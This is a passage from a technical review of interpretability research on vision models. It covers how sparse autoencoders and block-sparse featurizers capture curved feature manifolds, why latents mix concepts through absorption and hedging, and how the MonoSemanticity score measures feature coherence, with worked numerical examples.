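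Bhalla and colleagues prove that global capture is possible under strict conditions. If the manifold lies in a flat space of k dimensions, k latents must span exactly that space, and the directions of any two latents in the SAE must have a cosine similarity below 1/(2k − 1). For a circle, k is 2 and the limit is 1/3. If the SAE also reconstructs the manifold accurately, an ideal method of choosing the active latents will capture it with an error similar in size to the reconstruction error. In a tiled circle, neighbouring latents 30 degrees apart have a similarity of 0.87, far above the limit. The theorem does not guarantee that training will produce latents that meet these conditions or that a real encoder will choose among them ideally.

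Experiments by Bhalla and colleagues suggest that SAEs usually fall short of this ideal. They first trained SAEs on sums of known shapes, including circles, spheres and helices. Global capture worked best with a quota of about four active latents. Unrelated groups of latents shared each shape when the quota was smaller. When it was larger, many redundant latents fired for each point and no small group accounted for the whole shape, which they call dilution.

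Bhalla and colleagues found dilution again in five types of SAE trained on Meta's language model Llama 3.1-8B. The model's activations for colour words vary in lightness and form a circle of hues, while those for years lie along a curve. Reconstructing these manifolds took many more latents than the manifolds have dimensions. For years, some latents tracked the final digit and fired on every tenth year, while others tracked the decade. The manifolds also affect the model's output. When the researchers gradually moved an activation from the typical value for Wednesday to that for Thursday, the probabilities of the model's answers changed smoothly. These results come from text, so they are only indirect evidence about vision models, but Gorton's curve latents look like the same kind of tiling.

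Researchers can try to regroup the latents after training. Comparing directions works poorly, because latents on opposite sides of a circle point in opposite directions. Bhalla and colleagues instead used an Ising model, a tool from physics, to estimate how strongly each pair of latents tends to fire together or exclude each other after accounting for the activity of the other latents. This separated the latents for colours, days and temperatures, and revealed a manifold for scientific uncertainty that nobody had looked for. However, latents for orange and pumpkin could also have a strong positive link simply because the two concepts occur together. Bhalla and colleagues regard regrouping as a workaround.

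### Block-Sparse Featurizers

The method that found the curve block is designed to avoid this regrouping. Fel and colleagues call it a Block-Sparse Featurizer (BSF). It differs from an SAE mainly in what it counts as one active unit:

1. The encoder calculates several numbers for each block. They can be negative, because there is no ReLU.
2. The BSF calculates the norm of each block, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers.
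3. It keeps the k blocks with the largest norms and sets all the others to zero.
4. The decoder multiplies each remaining number by its direction and adds the results to reconstruct the activation vector.
5. Training reduces the squared error of the reconstruction.

Suppose that, for one patch, a hue block has the values (0.69, 0.40) and another block has (0.3, −0.4). Their norms are 0.8 and 0.5. If only one block can stay active, the hue block does because its norm is larger, and it keeps both its values. Its norm measures how strongly the colour is present, and its angle of 30 degrees corresponds to orange.

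The individual numbers in a block have no fixed meaning, because rotating the block's axes changes neither its norm nor the reconstruction. Fel and colleagues therefore analyse all of a block's activations together to find the directions in which they vary most. They also built two variants. The Grassmannian BSF, which they used for the curves, makes the directions within each block perpendicular and uses the same ones to encode and decode. The group lasso BSF shrinks the norms of all blocks and drops those that reach zero, so the number of active blocks can vary.

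When Fel and colleagues generated data from known manifolds, the best block for each manifold recovered 93 to 97% of its variation, depending on the variant. A standard SAE recovered about 53%. The data matched the assumptions behind BSFs exactly, so the result shows that the method works when those assumptions hold.

Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026), in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, ran an independent test with 64 straight features and 64 curved ones. They also tried grouping an SAE's latents after training, and they repeated the test with features that tended to occur together. The figures are the average share of each feature's variation that the method recovered:

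| Method | Independent features | Co-occurring features |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, ungrouped latents | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| SAE, grouped by ValuePCA | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| SAE, grouped by partial correlation | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| BSF | 0.77 | 0.77 |

Co-occurrence made both grouping methods worse but did not affect the BSF. However, the BSF sometimes split a curved feature between two blocks, even when it had as many blocks as there were features. In other cases, one three-dimensional block contained as many as three separate straight features. A new rule that makes overlapping blocks compete raised the share of well-recovered manifolds from 0.77 to 0.90.

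### How many dimensions do visual concepts use?

Fel and colleagues trained BSFs on patch activations from DINOv3 and measured how many of each block's dimensions the activations used. Their main measure was stable rank, which is roughly the total variation in a block divided by the variation along its strongest direction. A straight line has a stable rank of 1, and an evenly covered circle has a stable rank of 2. The average stable rank levelled off between 2 and 4, even when each block had 16 dimensions.

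In a second analysis, which supported the same conclusion, Fel and colleagues calculated how many bits it takes to describe an activation vector with a given accuracy, including the bits that specify which units are active. Specifying which 2 of 100 blocks are active takes about 12 bits. If each block has three dimensions, an equivalent SAE has 300 latents, and specifying which 6 are active takes about 40 bits. Larger blocks therefore need fewer bits to specify the active units, but more to specify the values inside each block. Descriptions were shortest with blocks of two to four dimensions for the Grassmannian BSF, and one to three for the simplest BSF. The differences between nearby sizes were small, and Fel and colleagues caution against relying on any exact number.

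The result of two to four also depends on the measure. Stable rank gives little weight to weaker directions, so the curve block would score below 4 even though its first three harmonics occupy six dimensions. Effective rank gives them more weight, and it averaged about 10 in 16-dimensional blocks for two of the three variants and about 3 for the group lasso. The average is also per block rather than per concept, so it overstates the number of dimensions per concept when blocks merge separate features, as some did in Jerpelea and Ananthram's test, and understates it when blocks split a feature. The evidence that many visual features need more than one direction is stronger than the evidence for any particular number.

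Fel and colleagues also report that single blocks detect ImageNet classes better than single latents do. Part of this advantage may arise because they fitted the best direction within each block for each class, which can't be done with a single latent.

### The Minkowski Representation Hypothesis

BSFs assume that a concept occupies a small flat space, within which activations can take any shape. Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, make a more specific proposal about the shape. They suggest that a model describes each patch by its position among a few landmarks, or archetypes. A patch of rabbit might count as a rabbit among animals, brown among colours and fluffy among textures. An invented version would be:

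x = (0.9 rabbit + 0.1 cat) + (0.8 brown + 0.2 grey) + (1.0 fluffy)

Each word stands for the vector of one archetype. The weights inside each pair of brackets are never negative and add up to 1, so each bracket is a weighted average that lies in the region between its archetypes. The Minkowski Representation Hypothesis is named after the Minkowski sum, which is the set of all points formed by adding one point from each region.

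Under the hypothesis, a feature has a maximum strength. A patch is represented as a weighted average of archetypes, so it can be no browner than the brown archetype, whereas one can move along a direction for brown indefinitely. If the hypothesis is correct, researchers should measure how close a patch is to an archetype rather than how far it lies along some direction.

Fel and colleagues arrived at this idea by studying an SAE with 32,000 latents that they trained on DINOv2's activations for 1.4 million images. Several findings did not fit the picture of sparse, nearly perpendicular directions. Three latents fired on every image and encoded position. Many latents had more similar directions than expected by chance. Others formed pairs with almost exactly opposite directions, such as vertical and horizontal lines, or white and black shirts. The circle for plain lines would make vertical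 and horizontal opposites, but the shirts show that opposite pairs also occur without a circle. How often two latents fired together only weakly explained the arrangement, since its correlation with the similarity of their directions was just 0.28.

Fel and colleagues then tested the hypothesis more directly. They found that a straight line between two patch activations soon leaves the region where real activations lie, while a path through neighbouring activations stays close to it. This rules out some simple alternatives, but any curved manifold would give the same result. They also reconstructed each image's patches as weighted averages of archetypes, and about ten archetypes per image were enough to match the SAE's accuracy. This is impressive given the restriction to averages, but the archetypes were chosen anew for each image, whereas the SAE used the same 32,000 latents for every image.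 The archetypes also fell into groups that tended to be active together, as the hypothesis predicts.

Their theoretical argument starts from attention, the operation by which a transformer passes information between patches. Each attention head outputs a weighted average of vectors, and the layer adds the outputs of its heads. The result is a sum of weighted averages whatever the vectors represent, so this structure does not show that one head handles colour and another texture.

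Fel, Wang and colleagues (2026), in the conference version of the paper, call the proposal a working hypothesis. They also prove that activations from one layer are generally not enough to identify the separate regions, even if the hypothesis is true. For example, a regular hexagon is the Minkowski sum of two triangles, one upside down, but also of three line segments. The same set of activations could therefore come from two attributes with three archetypes each or from three attributes with two archetypes each. Fel and colleagues suggest that attention weights and earlier layers might show which description is right.

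### Can a feature with several dimensions have one meaning?

A block for hue needs at least two dimensions because hues form a circle, but the label "hue" still describes it well. Each position on the circle corresponds to a particular hue. Several dimensions can have one meaning if together they describe how one property varies.

Other blocks are harder to judge. One DINOv3 block in *Structuring Sparsity* covers cabbages and cauliflowers, and moving through it gradually changes leaves into florets. *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers* (Fel, Kowal and Byun) shows another that covers arches from base to top. An ordinary latent that fired on both cabbages and cauliflowers would be a blend, and its activation would not show which was present. The block keeps that information, but someone still has to decide whether the whole range should have one name.

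The shape of a block's activations can help distinguish one property from several. Suppose a two-dimensional block holds two separate features, orange and stripes. Some patches should lie at (1, 0), some at (0, 1) and some, such as those on a tiger, at (1, 1). If the block instead represented hue as a circle, red would lie at (1, 0) and yellow-green at (0, 1), but nothing would lie at (1, 1), because a surface cannot be fully both. This test works only if the separate features sometimes occur together. If the collection contained no striped orange things, (1, 1) would be empty for the separate features too.

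Controlled images provide better evidence. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues rendered twelve three-dimensional models, including a cow and a teapot, while moving an artificial sun around them. They searched DINOv3's blocks for those that followed the lighting and found one for brightness and one for cast shadows. Both responded on all twelve objects. Because the researchers selected these blocks for following the lighting, a test on new objects would be stronger. However, co-occurrence cannot explain the result, since every object appeared under the same range of lighting. Jerpelea and Ananthram similarly report blocks in DINOv3 and CLIP that carry colour, orientation or shape in artificial images, but most features in these two networks were spread over several blocks, and removing a feature's effect required removing quite a few blocks at once.

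The usual way of judging units puts such blocks at a disadvantage. The images that most strongly activate a hue block might show a red car, a green lawn and a blue door, which most people would say have little in common. A latent covering only the orange part of the same circle would look far more coherent. A fair comparison would show people where each image lies in the block, or compare the block with the whole group of latents that tile the circle.

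## Is perfect monosemanticity impossible?

A block for hue can have one meaning even though no single direction captures it, so a limit on single units may not apply to features. But most interpretability work still examines neurons and latents one at a time, and there are reasons to doubt that these can ever be perfectly monosemantic. A layer may have too few neurons to give every feature its own, SAE training may favour latents that mix concepts, and there may be no single correct list of concepts to judge a unit against.

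The evidence for these claims differs. Researchers can establish the shortage of neurons by counting, but SAEs don't have this shortage because they can have as many latents as researchers have the resources to train. SAE training favours mixing only in some circumstances. Whether a correct list exists depends partly on how concepts occur together in the data, and partly on whether the list has to match the words people use.

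### Too few neurons

If a layer represents more features than it has neurons, some features must share neurons. Some neurons could still be monosemantic, because the layer could represent each of its most useful features with a separate neuron and the rest with shared neurons.

When neurons are plentiful, as in the toy networks of Jermyn and colleagues, nearly every feature can have its own neuron without increasing the loss. The inputs to these networks had only 64 dimensions, with about eight features present at a time. Setting the neurons' initial offsets to about −1, so that none fired at first, produced highly monosemantic networks at every learning rate tested. On another task, calculating the absolute differences between features, the more monosemantic networks even had a lower loss, so mixing features within a neuron is not always the better solution.

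Even the cleanest of these networks still had about 64 neurons that responded to most features at once and together made a general correction to the output. The results also depended on sparsity. The neurons become more polysemantic once a typical input contains more than 64 features, which is the number of dimensions the input has.

A CLIP layer with about a thousand neurons probably represents many more features than that, though nobody knows how many. If every shade of orange counts as a separate feature, no layer could have a neuron for each one, which is one reason to treat hue as a single concept with several dimensions.

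### Rate, distortion and polysemanticity

An SAE can have more latents than a layer has neurons, but its training may still favour mixed ones. Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, give the most explicit account of why. They treat an SAE as a way of sending a message. The sender transmits the latent activations, and the receiver uses the decoder to rebuild the activation vector. Three quantities describe the result:

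- Rate (R) is the average number of active latents per input.
- Distortion (D) is the average squared distance between the activation vector and its reconstruction.
- Polysemanticity (P) is how far the latents' directions are from the true concepts.

The formula for the last is:

P = average over all latents of (1 − largest squared cosine with a true concept)

A latent that points exactly along the orange direction has a cosine of 1 with it and contributes 0. A latent halfway between two orthogonal concepts has a cosine of 0.71 with each, so it contributes 1 − 0.5, or 0.5. The formula treats all concepts as equally unrelated, as does the ratio that Jermyn and colleagues used.

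Suppose we set a maximum distortion and a maximum polysemanticity, and look for the SAE with the lowest rate that meets both limits. The monotonicity theorem states that reducing the maximum polysemanticity can never lower this rate. Similarly, for a given rate, it can never lower the minimum distortion. This is because the SAEs that meet the stricter limit are a subset of those that meet the looser one, so the best SAE in the subset can't be better than the best in the whole set.

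The theorem holds for any concepts and any data, but it is weak. The same proof would work for any additional requirement, such as a ban on negative numbers in the decoder, and the penalty can be zero. Mencattini and colleagues call monosemanticity "never a free lunch", but they acknowledge that for some data it carries no penalty.

To calculate the cost, they add several assumptions. The true concepts are orthogonal and either present or absent, the SAE has no offsets, and each latent writes one or more whole concepts into the reconstruction, never a fraction of one. A monosemantic SAE that writes only concepts that are present, and each of them once, then satisfies a simple equation:

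R + D = average number of concepts present per input

An active latent that writes one concept removes one unit of error, while a latent that writes two concepts together can remove two units and still add only one to the rate. If the best SAE at a given rate mixes concepts, a monosemantic SAE must have a higher rate to reconstruct the data equally well. A second theorem gives the minimum increase, but it assumes rather than proves that mixing is optimal.

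### Pumpkins, orange and stripes

A small example shows when mixing concepts in one latent is optimal. Suppose an SAE has two latents that can both be active at once, and patches can contain three concepts: pumpkin, orange and striped. One option is to have one latent for orange and another for striped. The other option replaces the orange latent with a joint latent, which fires only when orange and pumpkin are both present and adds both to the reconstruction. The probabilities here are invented, and each is the chance that a patch contains exactly the listed concepts. The errors are the number of concepts that the reconstruction gets wrong.

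| Concepts in the patch | Probability | Errors with orange and striped latents | Errors with joint and striped latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| Pumpkin | 0.05 | 1 | 1 |
| Orange | 0.08 | 0 | 1 |
| Striped | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| Pumpkin and orange | 0.20 | 1 | 0 |
| Pumpkin and striped | 0.02 | 1 | 1 |
| Orange and striped | 0.03 | 0 | 1 |
| All three | 0.02 | 1 | 0 |
| Average errors | | 0.29 | 0.18 |

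The joint latent does better on orange pumpkins and worse on other orange things. If i stands for pumpkin, j for orange and k for striped, the joint latent wins when

p(ij) + p(ijk) > p(j) + p(jk)

In this case the left side is 0.20 + 0.02 = 0.22 and the right side is 0.08 + 0.03 = 0.11, so the joint latent wins by 0.11. If p(j) rises to 0.25 and the share of empty patches falls to compensate, the right side becomes 0.28 and the pure orange latent wins by 0.06.

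The left side is the share of patches that are orange and show pumpkin, and the right side is the share that are orange but don't show pumpkin. So the joint latent is better if more than half of the orange patches show pumpkin. In the table, two thirds do. This rule assumes that orange and striped are the best pair of pure latents, which requires pumpkin to be the least common of the three concepts. Here pumpkin appears in 29% of patches, compared with 33% for orange and 37% for striped.

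The joint solution also has a lower rate, averaging 0.59 active latents per patch compared with 0.70 for the pure pair. Patches contain 0.99 concepts on average, so a monosemantic SAE needs a rate of at least 0.81 to match the joint solution's distortion of 0.18. Two pure latents are too few to match it. With three, one for each concept, and still at most two active at once, distortion falls to 0.02 and the rate rises to 0.97. A wider SAE can thus be both purer and more accurate, but it has more active latents on average.

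Mencattini and colleagues stress that the result depends on how often concepts occur together, not how strongly they are correlated. If 60% of patches showed pumpkin regardless of colour, and orange and stripes were even more common, pumpkin and orange would be uncorrelated, but the joint latent would still be favoured. If 40% of orange patches showed pumpkin and almost no other patches did, the correlation would be strong, but the pure orange latent would be favoured.

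In one of their simulations, an SAE with three latents started close to a monosemantic solution for four concepts, and training reduced the error by rotating the latents away from that solution. In another, 20 concepts shared six dimensions, so they could not all be orthogonal, and the trade-off between rate, distortion and polysemanticity still appeared.

### Splitting, absorption and hedging

Researchers have described three ways an SAE can fail to learn one latent per concept. They identified these mainly in language models, so the visual examples here are hypothetical.

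| | What happens | Visual example | Effect of more latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature splitting | Several narrow latents replace a broad one | "Dog" becomes "terrier", "poodle" and so on | More splitting |
| Feature absorption | A broad latent fails to fire where a narrower one does | The stripe latent does not fire on zebras | Usually more absorption |
| Feature hedging | A latent includes part of a related concept that has no latent of its own | The orange latent includes some pumpkin | Less hedging |

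Splitting is the least harmful. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) describes an SAE with one latent for words that begin with a lowercase "l" and another for words that begin with an uppercase "L". Both are easy to interpret, and a researcher who wants a general "L" detector can combine them.

Absorption is harder to notice. It requires a hierarchy, where one concept appears only when another does. Suppose every zebra patch is striped, and the stripe and zebra directions are orthogonal. With a clean latent for each, a zebra patch activates both at strength 1, which adds 2 to the sparsity penalty. The SAE could instead replace the zebra latent with one that points halfway between the two directions and activates at 1.41. That latent alone gives the same reconstruction, and the penalty falls to 1.41. The stripe latent then fires on striped shirts and crosswalks but not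 on zebras.

Chanin and colleagues reproduced this in a toy model with four orthogonal features and four latents. When the features were independent, the SAE recovered all of them perfectly. When a narrower feature could appear only alongside a broader one, the broader feature's latent stopped firing whenever the narrower feature was present. The other two latents were unaffected.

They then found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of publicly available ones. One latent appeared to detect words that start with "S" but did not fire on "short". A separate latent for "short" fired instead and supplied the first-letter information. Its direction was only about a fifth as closely aligned with "starts with S" as the main latent's, but it activated about five times as strongly. Top-activating examples would not reveal this gap because they show only where a latent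 fires. In a vision model, absorption would leave a hole in the stripe latent's map wherever there is a zebra. Spatial-SAE might fill some of these holes, but only where neighbouring patches still activate the stripe latent.

Hedging, by contrast, occurs because a latent can slightly reduce its average error by including a little of a correlated feature. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, trained an SAE with a single latent on two features. The second feature was present in a fifth of the inputs that contained the first, and in no others, as if every pumpkin were orange and a fifth of orange patches showed pumpkin. Since a fifth is less than half, the rule from the three-concept case predicts a pure orange latent. But the trained latent combined about four parts of the first feature with one part of the second, giving it a polysemanticity of about 0.06. The rule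 has a sharp threshold only because it assumes that a latent includes each concept fully or not at all, whereas a real latent can include a little pumpkin.

Increasing the sparsity penalty did not help, because the latent fires on the same inputs whether or not it includes the second feature. When the two features were positively correlated but could also occur separately, a strong enough penalty removed the mixing. When they were negatively correlated, the latent included a negative amount of the second feature. An SAE with a latent for each feature learned both features correctly despite the correlation.

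Chanin and colleagues measured hedging in language models by adding 64 latents to a trained SAE, continuing training, and checking whether the old latents shifted along the directions of the new ones. Such a shift suggests that the old latents had been representing concepts that lacked their own latents. The shifts were much smaller in wider SAEs but persisted even with 65,536 latents.

In the hedging experiments, a latent stayed pure when the two features were independent, but in the account by Mencattini and colleagues, a joint latent can be preferable even for independent features if both are common. The SAE's offset probably explains the difference. In the hedging experiments, the offset absorbed the second feature's average contribution, so mixing could help only if the features were correlated. Mencattini and colleagues assume that the offset is zero. Most SAEs for vision models have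 an offset, so correlation may be the better guide to which visual concepts they mix.

### When an SAE recovers the true features

Mixing can also begin before the SAE receives the activations. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) derives an optimal solution for an SAE whose inputs contain features in superposition. In this solution, the SAE reads each feature along the direction in which the model stored it.

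One of their examples has three features in two neurons. One feature has its own axis, and the other two point in opposite directions along the second axis. Let the first feature be orange and the other two be vertical and horizontal lines, which had nearly opposite directions in DINOv2. Suppose a patch of orange tartan contains orange at 0.5, vertical lines at 1.0 and horizontal lines at 0.8. The lines mostly cancel out, so the activation vector is (0.5, 0.2). The SAE's activations are 0.5 for orange, 0.2 for vertical lines and 0 for horizontal lines. It reconstructs the activation vector perfectly, but orange now appears to be the strongest feature when it is the weakest.

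Cui and colleagues call this feature shrinking, or feature vanishing if the feature disappears completely. The SAE is hardly the cause in this example. An orange patch with faint vertical lines and no horizontal ones would produce the same activation vector, so no method could distinguish the two patches from this layer alone. The reconstruction error is low, so it can't be used to detect the problem.

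They also prove that in the limit of extreme sparsity, where inputs almost never contain more than one feature, an SAE recovers the features exactly and the solution is unique. In their experiments with artificial data, each latent responded to fewer features as the features became sparser, which fits this result. But extreme sparsity is not always necessary. In the absorption experiments, the SAE recovered four independent features perfectly even though one of them was present in a quarter of the inputs. Those features were orthogonal, so they could not cancel each other out.

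The guarantee does not cover patches of a photograph, which usually combine several concepts, though recovery may still succeed. Cui and colleagues also tested a remedy on a ResNet-18 image model, giving more weight to reconstructing neurons that already responded mainly to one class. The resulting latents were more consistent. This supports the remedy but does not test the theorem, because nobody knows the network's true features.

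### Can different dictionaries fit equally well?

*Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) explains that many SAE dictionaries (full sets of latent directions) can produce the same reconstruction, so accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee a unique set of latents. The paper also gives a classical uniqueness condition for a known dictionary, based on its spark, the smallest number of its directions that are linearly dependent. If the spark is greater than 2m, an activation vector has at most one exact description that uses m or fewer latents.

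Three directions in a plane, representing stripes, orange and fur, have a spark of 3. This is greater than 2 but not 4, so the condition guarantees a unique description for patches with one feature but not for patches with two.

The problem is harder when the SAE also has to learn the dictionary. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that if two features always occur together, reconstruction cannot separate them without further assumptions. In photographs, a colour and an object rarely occur together so strictly, but a striped texture and parallel edges do, so an SAE may have no basis for separating those two.

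In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) prove that, for some dictionaries, two encoders using the same dictionary can reconstruct the data equally well while activating different latents on some inputs. So even if two SAEs learn the same dictionary, a latent with the same direction in both could fire on different photographs.

They also prove a more encouraging result. Two SAEs will learn nearly the same dictionary and activate nearly the same latents if three conditions hold:

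1. Both SAEs have a low reconstruction error.
2. The latents that fire on any two inputs have directions that are close enough to orthogonal.
3. The data contain varied enough combinations of concepts, so that no two concepts always appear together.

Their experiments on DINOv2 are the most direct evidence here about vision. They trained several SAEs on the same DINOv2 patch activations, changing only the random seed. Each SAE had 4,096 latents, 40 of them active per patch. They then matched the latents of each pair of SAEs. Matched latents had an average cosine similarity of 0.836, or an angle of about 33 degrees. The sets of active latents had an average intersection over union of 0.519, so for a typical patch about 27 of the 40 active latents had active counterparts in the other SAE.

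A modified design raised the overlap between SAEs to 0.585. Adding a more powerful encoder then reduced the reconstruction error but lowered the overlap to 0.356. These results show that a single SAE is weak evidence for a definitive list of features. The latents could still be monosemantic, because two SAEs could divide the same concept into different but equally coherent parts.

### The case for a single dictionary

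Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* that a correct list of features may exist. They assume that each activation vector is an exact sum of at most K features from a fixed list, that the features occur in sufficiently varied combinations, and that their directions do not interfere too much. Under these assumptions, they prove that no other list can describe all the vectors exactly with fewer features per vector. A shorter list would sometimes need at least twice as many per vector.

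This is because combining concepts in one latent eventually becomes inefficient. A latent for "orange pumpkin" represents orange pumpkins efficiently, but to use it for an orange traffic cone, the SAE would need another latent to cancel out the pumpkin. In the three-concept case, the joint latent was the better solution because the SAE had too few latents and could leave out the cones with some added error.

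A second theorem covers SAEs that are too small for the full list of features. They should still recover the most common features, as long as the ones they leave out are rare enough and no two features always occur together. The three-concept case does not clearly meet the rarity condition, since the pumpkin that the SAE leaves out is present in 29% of patches.

Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two models that convert text into vectors, using SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents. About 70% of the latents in the 4,096-latent SAEs had a match in every larger SAE. When they trained SAEs on different collections of text, 26 to 59% of the latents matched.

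Two latents count as a match in these figures if their cosine similarity is at least 0.7, a lenient threshold. A latent halfway between two orthogonal concepts has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with each, so it could match a pure latent for either one. Matching latents by when they fire gave somewhat lower figures for persistence in larger SAEs, 60 to 66%. The results suggest that similar features often recur across SAEs, but do not show that those features are pure.

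The theory also predicts that broad features lost through splitting or absorption should return in large enough SAEs. This happened with a latent for words that begin with "a", which became less accurate as the SAE grew, then more accurate again at the largest sizes. But the dip disappeared when Peng and colleagues allowed more active latents in the smaller SAEs, so the main cause may have been too strict a limit on active latents.

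In a hierarchy, the latents' directions need not be unique, even if the latents fire on the right inputs. If every zebra is striped, an SAE can make the stripe latent fire more strongly on zebras and subtract some stripes from the zebra latent's direction. The reconstruction stays the same, and each latent still fires on the same patches as before. Someone who labels the latents by the images they fire on would see no difference, but increasing the zebra latent by hand would have a different effect in each version.

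Peng and colleagues assume that a correct list of features exists and derive testable consequences, but they do not claim to have proved that it exists. Continuous properties such as hue fit the assumption poorly, and even a unique mathematical list could contain features that people have no words for.

### What applies to vision models

Some of these results apply to any model. A layer with more features than neurons cannot give each feature its own neuron, and requiring purer latents can never improve the best possible trade-off between rate and distortion. Neither result shows that a vision SAE must have polysemantic latents.

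The results that quantify the penalty need stronger assumptions, and vision models probably violate several of them. Mencattini and colleagues acknowledge that concepts in real networks may not be orthogonal, and may not be simply present or absent. Without a list of true concepts, nobody can calculate P for a vision model. Mencattini and colleagues audited substitute measures for language models and found none that clearly followed the theory.

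SAEs for vision models plausibly mix colours and textures with the objects that usually have them. Visual concepts co-occur, patches contain several at once, and SAEs limit how many latents can be active, all of which encourage mixing. But the direct evidence for absorption and hedging comes from toy models and language models.

Researchers could test this by training SAEs on activations from one vision model, using sets of photographs that differ only in what share of the orange things are pumpkins. If co-occurrence in the SAE's training data causes the mixing, the orange latent should respond less to grey pumpkins as that share falls. If its response stays the same, the vision model itself probably represents orange and pumpkin in overlapping directions, and changing the SAE's training data would not be enough to separate them.

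## How is the semantic coherence of a feature measured?

Researchers have no list of a vision model's true concepts, so they instead measure how much the images that activate a unit have in common. The judges they use apply different rules to colour and texture.

### The MonoSemanticity score, step by step

The MonoSemanticity score (MS) comes from *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*. It is the average similarity of pairs of images, weighted by how strongly both images activate the unit. Pach and colleagues calculate it in five steps:

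1. They run every image through a reference encoder, a separate vision model that turns each image into a vector called an embedding. Their usual choice is DINOv2.
2. For each pair of images, they compute the cosine similarity of the two embeddings.
3. They record the unit's activation on every image and rescale the results so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1.
4. For each pair, they multiply the two rescaled activations to get a weight.
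5. They average the similarities using these weights.

If a is an image's rescaled activation and s is the similarity of a pair, the score is

MS = Σ aₙaₘsₙₘ ÷ Σ aₙaₘ

where both sums run over all pairs of different images. Suppose a unit has rescaled activations of 1, 0.8 and 0.2 on three images and 0 on all the others, which therefore have no weight:

| Pair | Weight | Similarity | Weight × similarity |
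|---|---|---|---|
| First and second | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.56 |
| First and third | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| Second and third | 0.16 | 0.1 | 0.016 |
| Total | 1.16 | | 0.596 |

The score is 0.596/1.16, or about 0.51. It is this high because the two images that activate the unit most are similar, and their similarity has the most weight in the average. If all three pairs had a similarity of 0.1, the score would be 0.1 regardless of the activations.

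The formula printed in Pach and colleagues' paper divides by the number of pairs instead of the total weight, which cannot be how they obtained their results. In a collection of 50,000 images, a latent that fired at full strength only on 50 identical photographs would score about 0.000001, yet they report scores as high as 1.00. *MonoLoss* (Nasiri-Sarvi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) gives the version that divides by the total weight, which fits the reported scores, and attributes the corresponding algorithm to Pach and colleagues.

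Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues also found a way to get the same result without comparing every pair. If h is an image's embedding, scaled to length 1, then

MS = (‖Σ aₙhₙ‖² − Σ aₙ²) ÷ ((Σ aₙ)² − Σ aₙ²)

where the sums now run over single images. On 65,536 images, this reduced the computing time from about 25 minutes to 1.2 seconds. The score is now cheap enough to use during training, and Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues train SAEs to increase it. A high score is then weaker evidence of monosemanticity, because training has aimed at the score itself. They therefore also report class purity, the share of a latent's activating images that belong to its most common class. But class purity depends on object labels, so a latent that fired on ten orange things from ten classes would have a purity of only 0.1.

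### Weak responses count too

MS includes weak activations, which are missed when only the top-activating images are inspected. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues show a latent whose five top-activating images all relate to polar bears or ice, while the images that activate it more weakly include sports and food. Someone who saw only the top five would probably call the latent monosemantic.

The drawback is that MS depends heavily on how often a unit fires. Suppose a latent fires at full strength on five photographs and not at all on 95 others. If the similarity is 0.7 among the five and 0.01 for every other pair, the latent's score is 0.7. A neuron with the same five top-activating images that responded at about half strength to nearly all the others would score only 0.015, because the other pairs, though each has a smaller weight, are far more numerous.

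Neurons in CLIP's residual stream probably resemble this second unit. Their values can be negative or positive, so rescaling places an ordinary image somewhere in the middle of the range. In each layer that Pach and colleagues tested, the original neurons had an average score of 0.0135, with a standard deviation of 0.0004 or less. The score probably mostly reflects the average similarity of the whole collection, since a thousand neurons are unlikely to all be equally incoherent.

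Results with a different reference encoder support this interpretation. When Pach and colleagues replaced DINOv2 with a smaller version of CLIP, the same neurons had an average MS of about 0.48. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* reports that a CLIP model of similar size gives different images embeddings with an average similarity of 0.52. A low MS is therefore weak evidence that the images that activate a neuron most strongly are unrelated.

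### Do people agree with the score?

Pach and colleagues tested MS against human judgement with 1,000 questions, each comparing two image grids. They recruited 71 people on a crowdworking site, had three of them answer each question, and took the majority answer.

The majority chose the unit with the higher score 79.0% of the time. Agreement was 55.7% when the two scores differed by less than 0.1, and 93.5% when they differed by 0.8 to 0.9. The 55.7% figure comes from 126 pairs of units and is not reliably better than chance. A table in the paper's appendix gives slightly different results, with 100% agreement for the pairs whose scores differed most and an implied overall rate of about 81%. Both sets of results indicate that people's choices usually match MS when the scores differ widely, but that small differences in score mean little.

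The choice of reference encoder hardly affected agreement. When Pach and colleagues recalculated the scores with CLIP, agreement within each group of pairs changed by at most six percentage points. But the encoder did change the scale of the scores, since a difference of 0.2 to 0.3 corresponded to 71% agreement with DINOv2 and 93% with CLIP. Scores from different encoders are therefore not comparable, even if the encoders rank most units in a similar order.

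The study provides little evidence about colour or texture. All the units came from the last layers of CLIP and a similar model, SigLIP, or from SAEs trained on those layers, where object and scene features are more common. People also had to choose the set of images that looked more similar and "focused on the same thing", and these criteria can conflict. Photographs of a goldfish and a traffic cone do not look very similar overall, but both could count as focused on orange.

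### Would a pure colour feature score low?

A reference encoder that groups images mainly by object could give a colour feature a low score even if the feature had only one meaning. Suppose an encoder assigns a similarity of 0.7 to two photographs of the same kind of object and 0.1 to photographs of different kinds, regardless of colour. Three units each fire equally on ten photographs. The first unit's photographs all show pumpkins, so its score is 0.7. The second fires on five phones and five rulers, which form 20 matching pairs and 25 mixed ones:

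MS = (20 × 0.7 + 25 × 0.1)/45 ≈ 0.37

The third unit fires on ten different orange things and scores 0.1. The phone-and-ruler unit therefore scores much higher than the orange unit, even though it has two meanings.

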